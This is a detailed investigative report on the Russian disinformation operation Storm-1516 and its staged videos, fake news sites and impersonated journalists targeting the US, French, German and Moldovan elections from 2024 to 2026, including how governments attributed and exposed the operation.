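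The Russian operators supplied footage for a suspicion of postal voting that Americans were already spreading. Two days before the Bucks County video, Cliff Maloney, who ran a pro-Trump canvassing group, falsely claimed that nobody lived at an address in Erie where 53 people were registered to vote. The address was a Benedictine monastery, and the nuns said they lived there. Maloney left his post up, according to CyberScoop.

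### The Georgia video and a payment of $100

On 31 October an X account called AlphaFox78 posted a video of a man who said he was from Haiti and was voting for Harris several times in Georgia, a closely contested state. The man and his identity cards were fake. Brad Raffensperger, the state's Republican secretary of state, called the video "obviously fake" that night and said it was probably the work of Russian trolls, PBS reported.

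ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA agreed in a joint statement the next day, 1 November. They also blamed Russia for a second false story, that someone connected with the Democratic campaign had taken a bribe from an entertainer. The false claim was that Harris had taken money to warn the musician Sean Combs of a police raid. VIGINUM traced the story's first appearance to a CopyCop account on the video site Rumble on 30 October.

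A Massachusetts man ran the AlphaFox78 account, which had more than 650,000 followers. He told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin broadcaster, had paid him $100 to post the Georgia video. Rosales and Murphy, in *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, describe about ten earlier payments of the same size. The first were for memes, which the man considered harmless, and the later requests were for election videos. He said he had also taken money to post the story about Combs.

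Boikov, known online as "AussieCossack", was living in the Russian consulate in Sydney, where he was seeking asylum. He worked for Russian state media, and Australia's public register listed him as an agent of a foreign power. Linvill and Warren had already found that he was prominent in distributing Storm-1516's stories.

The evidence for the payments is fairly strong, because the man admitted to them and a person with knowledge of the transfers confirmed several to CNN. The evidence for his innocence is weaker. He sent CNN cropped screenshots in which he seemed to ask whether the video was genuine, and Boikov seemed to reply that "some big accounts have posted it". But CNN found that AlphaFox78 was the first account to post it, so a quick search could have raised doubts. The man said that he had not known about Boikov's work for Russian state media and that Boikov had told him not to talk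 to CNN. Boikov did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish his role in the operation or whose money he was spending.

The number of views the $100 bought is also unclear. Rosales and Murphy give more than 2.6 million in one place and more than half a million in another, both supposedly at the time of deletion. The smaller number may be from an earlier date, or may include only people who played the video rather than everyone who was shown the post. Copies kept circulating after the original was deleted.

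The staged Georgia and Bucks County videos both showed Black men with foreign accents committing fraud for Harris, as Trump and his allies were warning that immigrants would vote illegally. Josephine Lukito, who studies Russian disinformation at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Associated Press that such casting was a common way to exploit racism and fears about immigration.

### The federal warnings and the result

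Federal officials publicly blamed Russia much sooner for the last stories than for the first. All the claims in this table are false.

| Story | First known posting | Early denial or refutation | Federal officials' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and the hit-and-run | 2 September | San Francisco police, by 5 September | 23 September |
| Walz and the former pupil | 16 October | The real man, by 21 October | 22 October |
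| Torn-up ballots in Bucks County | 24 October, afternoon | County officials, within about three hours | 25 October, at night |
| Repeat voting in Georgia | 31 October | Georgia's secretary of state, that night | 1 November |

In *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (Tuquero, 2024), Linvill credited the intelligence agencies with a deliberate effort to identify Russian fabrications "quickly and directly". The later stories were also easier to refute, because a county can recognize fake versions of its own envelopes, whereas an invented crash leaves no record that could disprove it. The government has since closed some of the units that identified Russian fabrications.

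On 4 November the three agencies called Russia "the most active threat" and warned of fake videos in which Americans appeared to attack each other over politics. One such video appeared on election day, with the false claim that two Harris supporters had beaten up a Trump voter at a polling place in Wisconsin. By warning in advance, officials could reach people before they saw the video, whereas even a prompt denial would come after other users had copied it.

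Trump won with 312 electoral votes to Harris's 226, and carried both Pennsylvania and Georgia. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that malicious activity had not materially affected the security or integrity of election infrastructure. Her statement did not address what voters believed. Linvill thought that Russian influence had played "only a marginal role", as one of a thousand factors in Trump's victory. He also pointed out that the fraud stories of the final days were preparation for a Trump defeat, which they would have helped his supporters to dispute.

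The operators had moved on to new work before the US Treasury imposed sanctions in December on people and organisations it linked to the fabrications. On 6 November, the day after the vote, pro-Russian accounts were sharing the staged video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning a mannequin in Trump campaign clothing. The caption on one post urged Trump to stop sending Ukraine money, and Linvill told Tuquero that "it's all about Ukraine".

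## French and European Parliament elections since 2024

On 26 May 2024, two weeks before the European Parliament election, the operators of Storm-1516 posted a YouTube video about European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. A woman posing as an activist for Germany's Green party falsely accused her of helping a Russian metals company evade EU sanctions. X accounts with large followings then spread the video. The accusation was odd for a Russian operation, since it assumes that evading sanctions is wrong. It makes more sense as an attempt to make von der Leyen look dishonest to voters who supported Ukraine, and the German Greens were among Ukraine's firmest supporters.

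Von der Leyen was not standing for a seat, so voters could not vote directly against her. Her centre-right group again won the most seats, and the new Parliament elected her to a second term in July.

### The false "Macron bonus"

The far right's victory in the French part of that election led President Emmanuel Macron to dissolve the National Assembly on 9 June and call early elections for 30 June and 7 July. On 19 June somebody registered a web address almost identical to that of Ensemble, Macron's coalition, but with "24" instead of "2024". The site copied Ensemble's design and falsely offered voters a "Macron bonus" of €100 for their vote. To claim it, they had to email their social security numbers to a genuine address belonging to Renaissance, Macron's party.

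Anyone taken in by the offer would have sent the numbers to Renaissance, so the operators were probably not trying to collect them. The real address made the site more convincing, and any replies would have given the party sensitive data it had never requested.

VIGINUM has high confidence that CopyCop's operators registered the site. It was hosted at two IP addresses that also hosted a fake Berlin newspaper. Other CopyCop sites had neighbouring IP addresses, including one for a casino hotel that was registered about three weeks earlier. Neighbouring addresses are weak evidence by themselves, but investigations by Microsoft and Recorded Future also pointed to CopyCop.

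The site's reach is unknown. VIGINUM gave no visitor numbers when it described the case, and only Renaissance could say how many people wrote in. Ensemble lost dozens of seats and finished second to an alliance of left-wing parties, but polls had forecast heavy losses before the site existed.

### Stolen bylines and stories about the Macrons

The operation kept producing stories about France after the election. Daly's *Fake News Flooding Europe?* reports that NewsGuard tracked five major ones between December 2024 and March 2025, which together drew 55.8 million views. Each followed a statement by Macron supporting Ukraine or European rearmament, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026). For example, a fake video of Islamists threatening to set fire to Notre-Dame came out in January 2025, six days after Macron warned the armed forces that Russia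 would remain a danger for years.

By the end of February 2026, NewsGuard had counted 20 false claims about France in fourteen months, which together had 194 million views. That averages almost ten million views per claim, but the total doesn't show how many of the views came from France, and a few claims could account for most of them.

In 2025 the operators also began to publish articles under the names and photographs of working journalists. Most of CopyCop's earlier reporters were invented, like DC Weekly's "Jessica Devlin", and gnidaproject's researchers thought this was the first time Storm-1516 had impersonated real ones. One victim was Romain Fiaschetti, who writes mainly about entertainment and sport for the magazine *Public*. A site called Courrier France 24 put his name on a false story that the French nuclear company Orano was sending radioactive waste to Armenia. Fiaschetti had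 never heard of the site, according to The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation*, and *Public* later found that it had impersonated several of his colleagues too.

Audrey Parmentier, a reporter for the news site StreetPress and a contributor to *Le Monde*, discovered that a fake outlet had been publishing under her name since March 2025. On 1 July it ran a story under her byline claiming that a surgeon had killed himself when he was about to reveal a secret about Brigitte Macron, the president's wife. The surgeon did not exist. Daly reported that his portrait was a stock photograph and that the video combined old news agency footage with AI-generated voices.

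A real name is more likely than an invented one to pass a quick search. But the person whose name is used can publicly deny the story and go to court. Parmentier sought legal action, and the editor of *Public* consulted a lawyer.

The operators prepared more carefully for a false story of February 2026 that linked Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They used the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a reporter for *Le Parisien*, and had already created 91 other fake articles under his byline to make him look like a regular contributor. *Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?* (Laborde, 2026) describes the site that carried the story as an imitation of another outlet, *France-Soir*, and the evidence as doctored screenshots of emails from the American Justice Department. A pro-Russian account that the operation often uses to reach French speakers shared the story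 first, and accounts that VIGINUM believes were paid then spread it further.

NewsGuard warned Cousin at 1.22 a.m. on 5 February. The site was offline by the end of the day, but the story had already drawn more than a million views. VIGINUM quickly attributed it to Storm-1516. Cousin told The Economist that, as a result, news coverage focused on the discovery of the fake rather than the accusation.

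### The municipal elections of March 2026

France held municipal elections on 15 and 22 March 2026. Storm-1516 imitated the campaign site of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris backed by Macron's party. The fake site falsely claimed that he planned to turn the Centre Pompidou, a modern art museum, into a centre for migrants. Its address, which the Polish research institute IES (2026) translates as "Macron with Bournazel", also tied him to an unpopular president. The story came with a crude video of African people in a litter-strewn Paris, which The Economist said "flopped".

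VIGINUM identified three foreign campaigns around the vote besides Storm-1516's. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, the agency's deputy head, described them to Pédech in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026). Matryoshka, another pro-Russian operation, imitated news organisations. A network that VIGINUM named Hydras Danbau used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites to spread divisive material. Rokh Solis, which VIGINUM linked to Israel without identifying who commissioned it, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates.

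Dougan had also been preparing for French elections on a larger scale. Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of VIGINUM, told a parliamentary hearing on 28 April that CopyCop had created nearly 120 fake French local news sites since the previous summer. According to the hearing's record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026), he thought the sites were not very well made. But most of their content was harmless local news, which could mislead readers and let the operators slip in criticism of the government.

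Dhiver said that none of the four campaigns had spread beyond its own accounts and sites. She partly credited public exposure and the technical details VIGINUM had given social media companies. The Bournazel story might have failed anyway, since it was unsophisticated and concerned a local race.

### The candidates for 2027

France will elect Macron's successor on 18 April and 2 May 2027. Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally led the polls in late August 2026 with 33 to 35 percent, according to Facta's *I tentativi di ingerenza della Russia sulle presidenziali francesi* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a centrist former prime minister, came next, followed by Jean-Luc Mélenchon of La France Insoumise and Raphaël Glucksmann, a centre-left member of the European Parliament.

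Philippe was the first declared candidate Storm-1516 attacked. In July 2026, social media posts falsely claimed he was too ill to serve as president. French services detected the campaign on 21 July, and by 24 July security officials had told *Le Figaro* about it. The officials said the fakes had not spread far and were fairly easy to refute, according to a summary in InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026).

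The attack on Glucksmann followed within days. A site imitating the investigative outlet Blast published a false story that his partner, the journalist Léa Salamé, had tried to bribe reporters to write favourably about him. It included forged documents, AI-generated voices and a fake video. Glucksmann made the attack public on the night of 3 August, after the SGDSN, VIGINUM's parent body, had warned him. An anonymous security source told the news agency AFP that this story and the one about Philippe came from Storm-1516, according to The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia* (2026). The source gave no technical evidence, but the SGDSN's warning strengthens the attribution.

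The story about Glucksmann also received little attention online. AFP's source was more worried about the quality of the AI-generated video, which the source said was "quite difficult" to recognise as a fake, according to European Pravda's *How Kremlin is trying to influence the French elections* (2026).

On 29 August VT Foreign Policy, a website that spreads pro-Kremlin material, published another false story about Glucksmann, claiming that he had helped set up torture prisons in Georgia and Ukraine. The only source was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, as *Fact check* (Fornusek, 2026) pointed out. The Foundation also produces its own stories, so this one may not count towards Storm-1516's total.

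The fakes about Gabriel Attal, another former prime minister and presidential contender, are harder to attribute. One falsely claimed that he had inherited a drug business. Others imitated reports from French and foreign broadcasters and newspapers, and gave contradictory accounts of his views on student protests. Matryoshka usually imitates established media in short videos, but Storm-1516 sometimes does too. By mid-October NewsGuard had counted 89 Matryoshka fakes about French presidential candidates. It attributed seven claims since the summer to Storm-1516, three of which imitated real news outlets.

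Commentators have read the choice of targets as an attempt to help Le Pen. In second-round polls, Philippe came closest to her of the candidates from Macron's camp, often within the margin of error. European Pravda argued that Glucksmann could also threaten her in the second round, because he might attract both left-wing and centrist voters, and that Mélenchon would be her easiest opponent. But Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal are also among the strongest supporters of Ukraine in the race, so an operation aimed only at Ukraine's supporters would have chosen the same three. The choice of targets alone therefore cannot show whether the operators want Le Pen to win or would settle for weakening her rivals.

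Moscow responded on 25 August by mocking the candidates for campaigning on the "Russian threat", according to Boursorama's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026).

### Exposing an operation during a campaign

France first publicly attributed a large set of these stories on 6 May 2025, when VIGINUM published its report on 77 operations and the French Foreign Ministry condemned Russia's conduct as "unworthy of a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council". The ministry also told social media companies that they had to take responsibility under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The condemnation came ten months after the early election, too late for voters who had seen the false Ensemble site.

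French officials have since become much faster at tracing new stories to the operations behind them. Brillant said VIGINUM can now do this in six hours for a familiar operation such as Storm-1516, while an unfamiliar one can take two and a half months. In January 2026 the government set up a network of officials and regulators to protect elections. During the municipal campaign it published a bulletin every Friday, even when it had found nothing.

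Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, told the Assemblée nationale hearing that investigators can either watch an operation to trace its source or expose it early and risk losing the trail. Outside election periods, they prefer to watch. During the municipal campaign, they told the affected candidates first and then published quickly.

Public exposure seems to have put some pressure on platforms. VIGINUM cannot order anyone to remove a post. It reports fake French websites to the body that manages French domain names, and fake accounts to the platforms, which decide whether to suspend them. Roche said platforms cooperated better than usual during the campaign, and thought the prospect of a weekly public bulletin had probably helped.

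The same publicity can also give the operators an audience. Dhiver told Pédech that the people behind pro-Russian operations like these want to be talked about more than believed. They partly succeeded in the summer of 2026. The false stories about Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal received wide media coverage although very few people had seen the originals, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes : qui a réellement vu les faux contenus ciblant des candidats* (2026). Five days later, RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) reported that some people thought it counterproductive to publicise the attacks at all.

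The case for publishing a denial is stronger when a false story is already spreading. The Epstein story had more than a million views within a day, so silence would have left many people with only the false version. Most people who heard the story about Philippe's health probably did so because officials and journalists had denied it. They learned that it was false, but the candidate's health had become a campaign topic.

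VIGINUM also can't tell voters how much harm a story has done. It measures visibility, and Brillant warned deputies not to confuse this with impact, which he defined as a change in behaviour and knew of no reliable way to measure. Accounts linked to Azerbaijan had drawn only a few dozen views in a campaign about the French territory of New Caledonia, yet he thought they had probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders. Low view counts for the stories about Philippe and Glucksmann are therefore reassuring but don't prove that the stories had no effect. The courts decide whether interference has distorted a vote.

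Storm-1516 has continued to operate despite being exposed. VIGINUM's count of its operations rose from 77 in the May 2025 report to more than 160 by April 2026 and at least 205 by July 2026. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The July figure covers France and other European countries, although European Pravda reported that all 205 operations were in France.

Officials face a further difficulty in 2027 because the candidates they have described as Storm-1516's victims are all opponents of the frontrunner. At the April hearing Sylvie Josserand, a National Rally deputy, argued that people exaggerate the effect of disinformation. She cited VIGINUM's finding that false information takes up 0.16 percent of the time the French spend on media. She called the agency an essential tool but said its effectiveness depended on its independence. VIGINUM belongs to the prime minister's office,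 and Roche, a government appointee, chairs the election network. He told the deputies it was still an open question whether a more independent body should do the job in 2027.

In July the government introduced a bill with penalties for electoral disinformation, and parliament was due to begin debating it on 20 October. An emergency court procedure against false information during campaigns already exists. It applies only to national elections, so it did not cover Bournazel's case, but it will be available in the presidential race.

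## German federal and state elections in 2025 and 2026

Germany's governing coalition broke up on 6 November 2024, and the country held an early federal election on 23 February 2025. Storm-1516's operators responded to the breakup by registering at least 99 German-language web addresses in three waves, starting on 19 November 2024. Most were for sites that did not yet have a false story to publish.

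### The sites prepared in advance

CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, exposed the sites a month before the vote. *Influence operation exposed* (Hock, Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newsroom's reporters found them with help from NewsGuard and the Gnida Project, the anonymous volunteers who publish the gnidaproject newsletter. They started from Presseneu, a site that had carried a false story in December and was still online. Its server also hosted two similarly designed sites that nobody had yet seen in use. The team then searched for more sites with the same features. Whoever registered them had combined random names with random addresses and used Gmail accounts that followed a common pattern. CORRECTIV eventually published a list of 102 domains.

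The sites had names such as "Widerhall" (Echo) and "Unabhängiger Nachrichtendienst" (Independent News Service). A few were empty, but many already published articles every day. NewsGuard found that these were AI rewrites of articles from the right-wing magazine *Compact*, pro-Russian blogs and RT's German service. The sites' content was therefore politically slanted even before they carried an outright fabrication.

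The sites were carelessly made. The Gnida Project noted in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* that every AI-written article had the same publication time, 9 a.m. UTC. Apart from Presseneu, none of the sites had an *Impressum*, a notice that German law requires and that a German reader might look for.

The Gnida Project told the news agency AFP that the operators keep a large network of sites supplied with AI-generated articles and activate one at a time when a campaign needs it, so they lose little if a single site is exposed. Raw Story carried the AFP report under the title *After U.S. election, Kremlin propagandist sets sights on German vote*.

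The German sites were also easier to trace than CopyCop's American ones. The operators had put the American sites behind Cloudflare, which conceals where a site is hosted, but they placed the German sites openly with three hosting companies. One of these, SIM-Networks of Mannheim, told CORRECTIV that it would deal with questions about the sites only if a court or prosecutor ordered it to. Hostinger, a Lithuanian company, said it was investigating, and the American company Namecheap did not reply.

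Darren Linvill examined some of the sites for CORRECTIV and called them "clearly consistent" with Storm-1516. The sites took material from real news outlets in the same way as earlier ones, and similar accounts distributed it. VIGINUM later attributed the domains to Dougan's CopyCop network. Dougan denied any connection with the Russian government, which he described to CORRECTIV as "a bunch of idiot bureaucrats who never get anything done". He didn't answer detailed questions about the sites.

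The network kept operating after the publicity. CORRECTIV updated its list of domains, *Einflussoperation enttarnt* (2025), on 4 February, twelve days after the German article came out. By then the operators had started using two more of the sites.

### The first stories about German politicians

Storm-1516 was attacking German politicians before the early election was called. On 29 July 2024 a throwaway YouTube account published an invented sexual story about Annalena Baerbock, the Green foreign minister, set during official travel in Africa. An advertisement in Nigeria's *Daily Post* repeated it the next day. Simeon Boikov, the broadcaster who later paid an American to post the false Georgia video, was among the first to share it on X. In August the story appeared on a CopyCop site called "Zeitgeschenen", a misspelling of the German word for current affairs. Posts repeating it were still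 circulating on X in January 2025, long after fact-checkers had refuted it.

The story about Marcus Faber got much less attention. Faber, a member of the liberal Free Democrats, chaired the German parliament's defence committee. On 5 November 2024, a CopyCop site called "Andere Meinung" (Other Opinion) published a deepfake video in which a speaker falsely claimed that Faber was a Russian agent. According to Facta, the speaker had the face of a former defence adviser in Faber's office.

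CORRECTIV, which first reported the video, suggested that it may have failed because the coalition collapsed the next day. The accusation was also implausible, since Faber was a firm supporter of Ukraine. He told CORRECTIV he "would have expected more sophistication from Russian propaganda". The operators had accused one of Russia's opponents of secretly helping Russia, as they had in the sanctions story about Ursula von der Leyen.

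Two weeks later, on the day the new wave of registrations began, they published a site imitating the German defence ministry's. It falsely announced that the army would recruit 500,000 men for a mission in Eastern Europe.

### Habeck, Merz and the Kenyan workers

The Greens had chosen Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor and economy minister, as their leading candidate. On 6 December an article and video falsely accused him of abusing a schoolgirl years earlier. CORRECTIV found no basis for the story and included it in its January investigation.

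One influencer may have been offered money to spread the Habeck story. In an early December post about the story, "Ganesha", a right-wing account on X, said it had turned down paid advertising from a "patriotic shop" and so avoided sharing something that was almost certainly fake. The person behind the account did not answer CORRECTIV's questions, so that post is the only evidence of the offer. A few days later, Ganesha shared the operation's next story and joked that neither Putin, Mossad nor Trump had paid for the post.

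A false story claimed that Germany had agreed to take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers, 750,000 of whom would qualify for fast naturalisation. It first appeared on 17 December in a sponsored article on the Kenyan news site Tuko. Presseneu repeated it two days later, citing Tuko and *The South African*, which had also published it for money. An intermediary told CORRECTIV that he had paid *The South African* as part of a larger campaign but would not name his client.

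Germany and Kenya had signed a migration agreement in September 2024, which made the story harder to dismiss. The agreement allowed for several thousand skilled workers and obliged Kenya to take back citizens living in Germany illegally (Šlerka, 2025, *Hacking Democracy*). Anyone who checked would have found the agreement, but would have had to look further to discover that the story's numbers were invented. Alina Lipp, a pro-Russian influencer, shared the Presseneu article on Telegram the day it came out. Her channel had more than 180,000 subscribers, and the post had over 50,000 views.

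Lipp was one of a small group who repeatedly shared Storm-1516's German stories soon after they appeared. Others were Michael Wittwer, a former candidate for the far-right party Pro Chemnitz, and the pro-Russian activist Jovica Jović. Alena Dirksen, who had owned a Russian restaurant in Saxony, often passed on their posts. All four had some connection with the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Lipp and Jović appeared in articles on its website, although Jović said the Foundation had used his video without his consent and that he had distanced himself from it. He and Dirksen denied being offered money.

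The operators published three more false stories before the final week of the campaign. On 22 January an X account claimed that an Islamist had murdered a German woman who was in fact missing. On 30 January the operators accused Habeck and his fellow Green Claudia Roth of corruption involving works of art, and on 3 February they claimed that Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate for chancellor, had a mental illness.

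Another false story, which accused Merz of abuse, came from the Foundation rather than Storm-1516. Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari (2025), in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, distinguished between the two sources but found that some of the same German-speaking accounts had spread stories from both. They could not establish from public information whether anyone had paid these accounts. Their report was a joint project of Alliance4Europe and CeMAS, a German research centre on extremism and disinformation.

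### How far the stories spread in German

CORRECTIV's investigation showed what the operators had prepared, but gave few figures for its audience. Smirnova and colleagues measured that on several platforms.

| Platform | Period | What they found | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 July 2024 to 11 February 2025 | 3,280 posts linking to Storm-1516's German sites | Leaves out videos that users uploaded directly |
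| Telegram | 4 July 2024 to 23 January 2025 | 692 posts with such links, in 395 channels and groups; 4.7 million views | Counts the same reader again for each post |
| TikTok | Up to February 2025 | Four videos from one account with 3.9 million views | Includes the Foundation's stories and possibly artificial views |

The Telegram posts averaged about 6,800 views. They appeared in right-wing extremist and conspiracist channels, whose readers were unlikely to be considering a vote for Habeck. A third of the posts (228) linked to the false abuse story about him.

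The stories could also reach people on TikTok, where an account called "Jens Menke" posted five videos with material from Storm-1516 and the Foundation. One of them had 1.7 million views. The account's usual posts were screen recordings of RT articles, which hardly anyone watched, and Smirnova and colleagues suspected that somebody had artificially boosted the successful videos. If so, the real audience was smaller than the view counts, although fake engagement can also lead a platform to recommend a video to real users.

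Politicians from the far-right AfD (Alternative for Germany) also spread some of this material, but both cases that Smirnova and colleagues documented involved the Foundation's content. Stephan Protschka, an AfD member of parliament, shared a false story that the Greens and Ukraine were recruiting young people and migrants to commit crimes and blame them on the AfD. His post on X had only 5,400 views. Facebook users, including three AfD district associations, shared it 230 times. An AfD group in Hamburg posted a Foundation video attacking German aid to Ukraine. The post had 391 views.

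The AfD produced far more material than Storm-1516. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the party published about 44,000 posts on X and 5,700 videos on TikTok, according to CeMAS's *Authoritarian Strategies Online* (2025). Storm-1516 was also only one of at least four Russian campaigns that CeMAS identified before the election. A German voter could easily have seen hostile posts about Habeck or Merz without encountering any of Storm-1516's stories.

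### Ballots without the AfD

In the last week of the campaign, the operators shifted their focus from the candidates to the vote, as they had in the United States. On 18 February, five days before the election, videos on X showed what seemed to be ballot papers from Leipzig that did not list the AfD. A post that tagged Elon Musk said the omission could invalidate the whole election.

The ballots were forgeries. One sign was that their list of parties began with number two, because the AfD, which they left out, was number one on the genuine ballot. Malashenko (2025) reported the city's same-day response in *Videos Do NOT Show Authentic German Election Ballots With AfD Left Out*, for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The city said it had printed all its available ballots in a single batch and had already sent more than 140,000 to postal voters, none of whom had reported a missing party.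 It also said it would tell election workers about the forgeries so that they could recognise any found during the count. Saxony's criminal police opened an investigation.

That evening, someone also wrote a correction for Community Notes, X's system for attaching context to posts. It pointed out the missing number and linked to the city's statement. Birdwatch Archive (2025) preserves the text but does not show whether X ever displayed it.

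On 20 February a German-language account posted another staged video, two minutes long, of somebody shredding postal ballots marked for the AfD, supposedly in Hamburg. Euromaidan Press' *Russia spreads fake videos to sway German elections toward pro-Russian AfD* reports that the state election commissioner rejected the video because the red envelopes had the wrong colour, labels and flaps. The operators had made a similar mistake with the envelopes in their Bucks County video four months earlier.

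Other fraud claims were circulating at the same time. On 21 February the Niedersächsischer Landeswahlleiter (2025), Lower Saxony's chief election officer, published a list of false claims with corrections and noted that people often share such claims without realising they are false. CeMAS found that false and misleading claims about the election's integrity drew millions of views before and after the vote. That figure covers claims from every source, including Germans who were mistaken, and doesn't measure how many people saw the two sets of staged ballots.

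Merz's conservatives won the election on 23 February. The AfD came second with its best result in a federal election, though the result alone does not show whether the fabrications helped the party.

### From a warning to a formal accusation

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, warned in November 2024 that foreign states might try to influence the election. It declined to comment on the network that CORRECTIV found, but said that registering domains in advance for particular campaigns was a known Russian tactic.

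The government first publicly linked Storm-1516 to the ballot videos on Friday 21 February, the last working day before the vote. The interior ministry's spokesperson pointed out that American agencies had already attributed a similar video of destroyed ballots to Russia (The Record, *German election targeted by Russian disinformation, security services warn*). Resemblance alone is weak evidence, and the ministry claimed only "indications" of a link to Storm-1516, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025).

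The warning came three days after the Leipzig videos and one day after the Hamburg video, in time for voters to consider it.

On 12 December 2025, the German government summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev. A foreign ministry spokesman, Martin Giese, said Germany could "now state definitively" that Russia had tried to influence and destabilise the election through Storm-1516 (Khera, 2025). The campaign had focused partly on Habeck and Merz (Connor, 2025). Giese also accused the GRU of a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024.

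Giese based the accusations on analysis by the German intelligence services and on a national attribution procedure, a formal process for deciding who was responsible, according to Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign*. commonspace.eu's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaign* quotes him as saying there was "absolutely irrefutable evidence". Outsiders cannot test secret intelligence findings, so the phrase shows the government's confidence more than it proves the accusations. But the public evidence also supports them. CORRECTIV and VIGINUM had both examined the German domains, and files that hackers published in November 2026 supported the account of Dougan's work for a Moscow think tank.

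Two governments with different leaders named the same operation, so the attribution does not depend only on the government of Merz, a victim of the campaign who had become chancellor by the time of the accusation. The interior ministry had issued its February warning under his predecessor, Olaf Scholz.

Nechayev rejected the accusations as "unfounded, unjustified, and absurd", according to an embassy statement quoted in TASS's *Russian ambassador rejects German accusations of state involvement in cyberattack on DFS* (2025). He called the summons another unfriendly step that would stir up hostility towards Russia. The statement also says German diplomats told him that Russian state agencies, particularly the GRU, controlled both Storm-1516 and the hackers. The German government said it would support new sanctions against those responsible.

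### The state elections of September 2026

Early in 2026, German domestic intelligence warned that Russian operations might focus more on local politics, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD, 2026), which studies extremism and disinformation. Several states were due to vote that September, including Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, both in the former East Germany.

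Before Saxony-Anhalt voted on 6 September, a one-minute video showed a man in white gloves taking ballots out of red envelopes and crossing out those marked for the AfD. He put aside a ballot for Merz's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) while a voice said in German that such ballots were fine. The scene was staged. DW's *Election fraud claims spread in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026), a fact check by Germany's international broadcaster, found that all three crossed-out ballots had the same name on them, that they lacked the hole that lets blind voters line up a template, and that the envelopes were already open when the man picked them up.

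The Gnida Project attributed the video to Storm-1516. The video closely resembles the operation's earlier ballot videos from Pennsylvania and Hamburg, but DW reported the attribution without giving the reasons for it, so the attribution is less certain than the link between CopyCop and the 2025 sites.

An X account associated with QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, posted the video with an English caption, and the post had 10,000 views. Other accounts shared the video in German and English on X and YouTube, so the total was higher. A mistake by the newspaper *Die Zeit* probably raised more suspicion than the video. The newspaper wrongly reported in its live blog that officials in Halle had begun counting postal ballots early, when they were only preparing for the count. A right-wing journalist's post calling this a scandal had more than 160,000 views. *Die Zeit* corrected its report.

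Much of the Russian material around the state elections came from Matryoshka. ISD counted 269 of its posts on X between 24 June and 1 September, and DW found more than 180 fakes on X, Bluesky and TikTok. Several falsely accused the CDU of planning fraud, and one claimed the party had registered ballots under the names of Nazi soldiers. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS told DW that most of Matryoshka's apparent audience was inauthentic. By early August the German authorities were monitoring Russian attempts to influence the votes, according to DW's *Hundreds of fake posts targeting German elections* (2026).

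The Gnida Project sees a closer relationship between Storm-1516 and Matryoshka than most researchers do. DW reported that the project has found technical links and similarities in content between Storm-1516 and fake media campaigns like Matryoshka's. ISD and Smirnova both attribute the state-election fakes to Matryoshka. If some of them belonged to Storm-1516, its part in those elections would have been much larger than one staged video.

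The AfD won 43.8 percent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, 23 points more than at the previous election, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election* (2026). It finished well ahead of the CDU, which had governed the state, but narrowly missed an absolute majority.

The evidence for Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania is thinner. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation* (Hock, 2026) reports that Storm-1516 tried to stir up voters before the elections in both states, but it does not name a story or give a view count for either. ISD also found fakes about Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, but those came from Matryoshka.

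## Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025

Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people between Ukraine and Romania, voted on 28 September 2025, seven months after Germany. President Maia Sandu, who wants Moldova to join the European Union, was not on the ballot, but her Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) risked losing its majority in parliament. Supporters of EU integration had won a 2024 referendum by a "razor-thin" margin, according to DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025).

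Storm-1516 was a small part of Russia's effort to unseat PAS. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin’s lost battle in Moldova* puts the cost of the whole campaign at about $150 million, based on open sources. Russia financed opposition parties and bribed voters and officials. Its security services also recruited about 150 men, who trained in Serbia to stage violent provocations.

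Much of the online activity had nothing to do with Storm-1516 either. Five days after the vote, the Moldovan government's Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation published *Manipulation tactics, techniques and procedures used by Russia to influence democratic processes* (2025). The centre found 1,347 inauthentic TikTok accounts, and just 8 percent of them had drawn over 42 million interactions. According to the centre's *Informational Threats Facing the Republic of Moldova* (2026), Evrazia, a Russian organisation linked to the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor, paid people up to 5,000 lei a month to make and share material against Sandu and PAS.

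### Tracing the stories from one post

The fullest account of Storm-1516's part in the election is by Nazari and colleagues, whose investigation began with a post on X. On 4 August, Daniel Gugger, a German-language conspiracy theorist who had spread the operation's stories before the German election, shared an article accusing PAS of corruption. The article came from EU Files, a site registered four days earlier.

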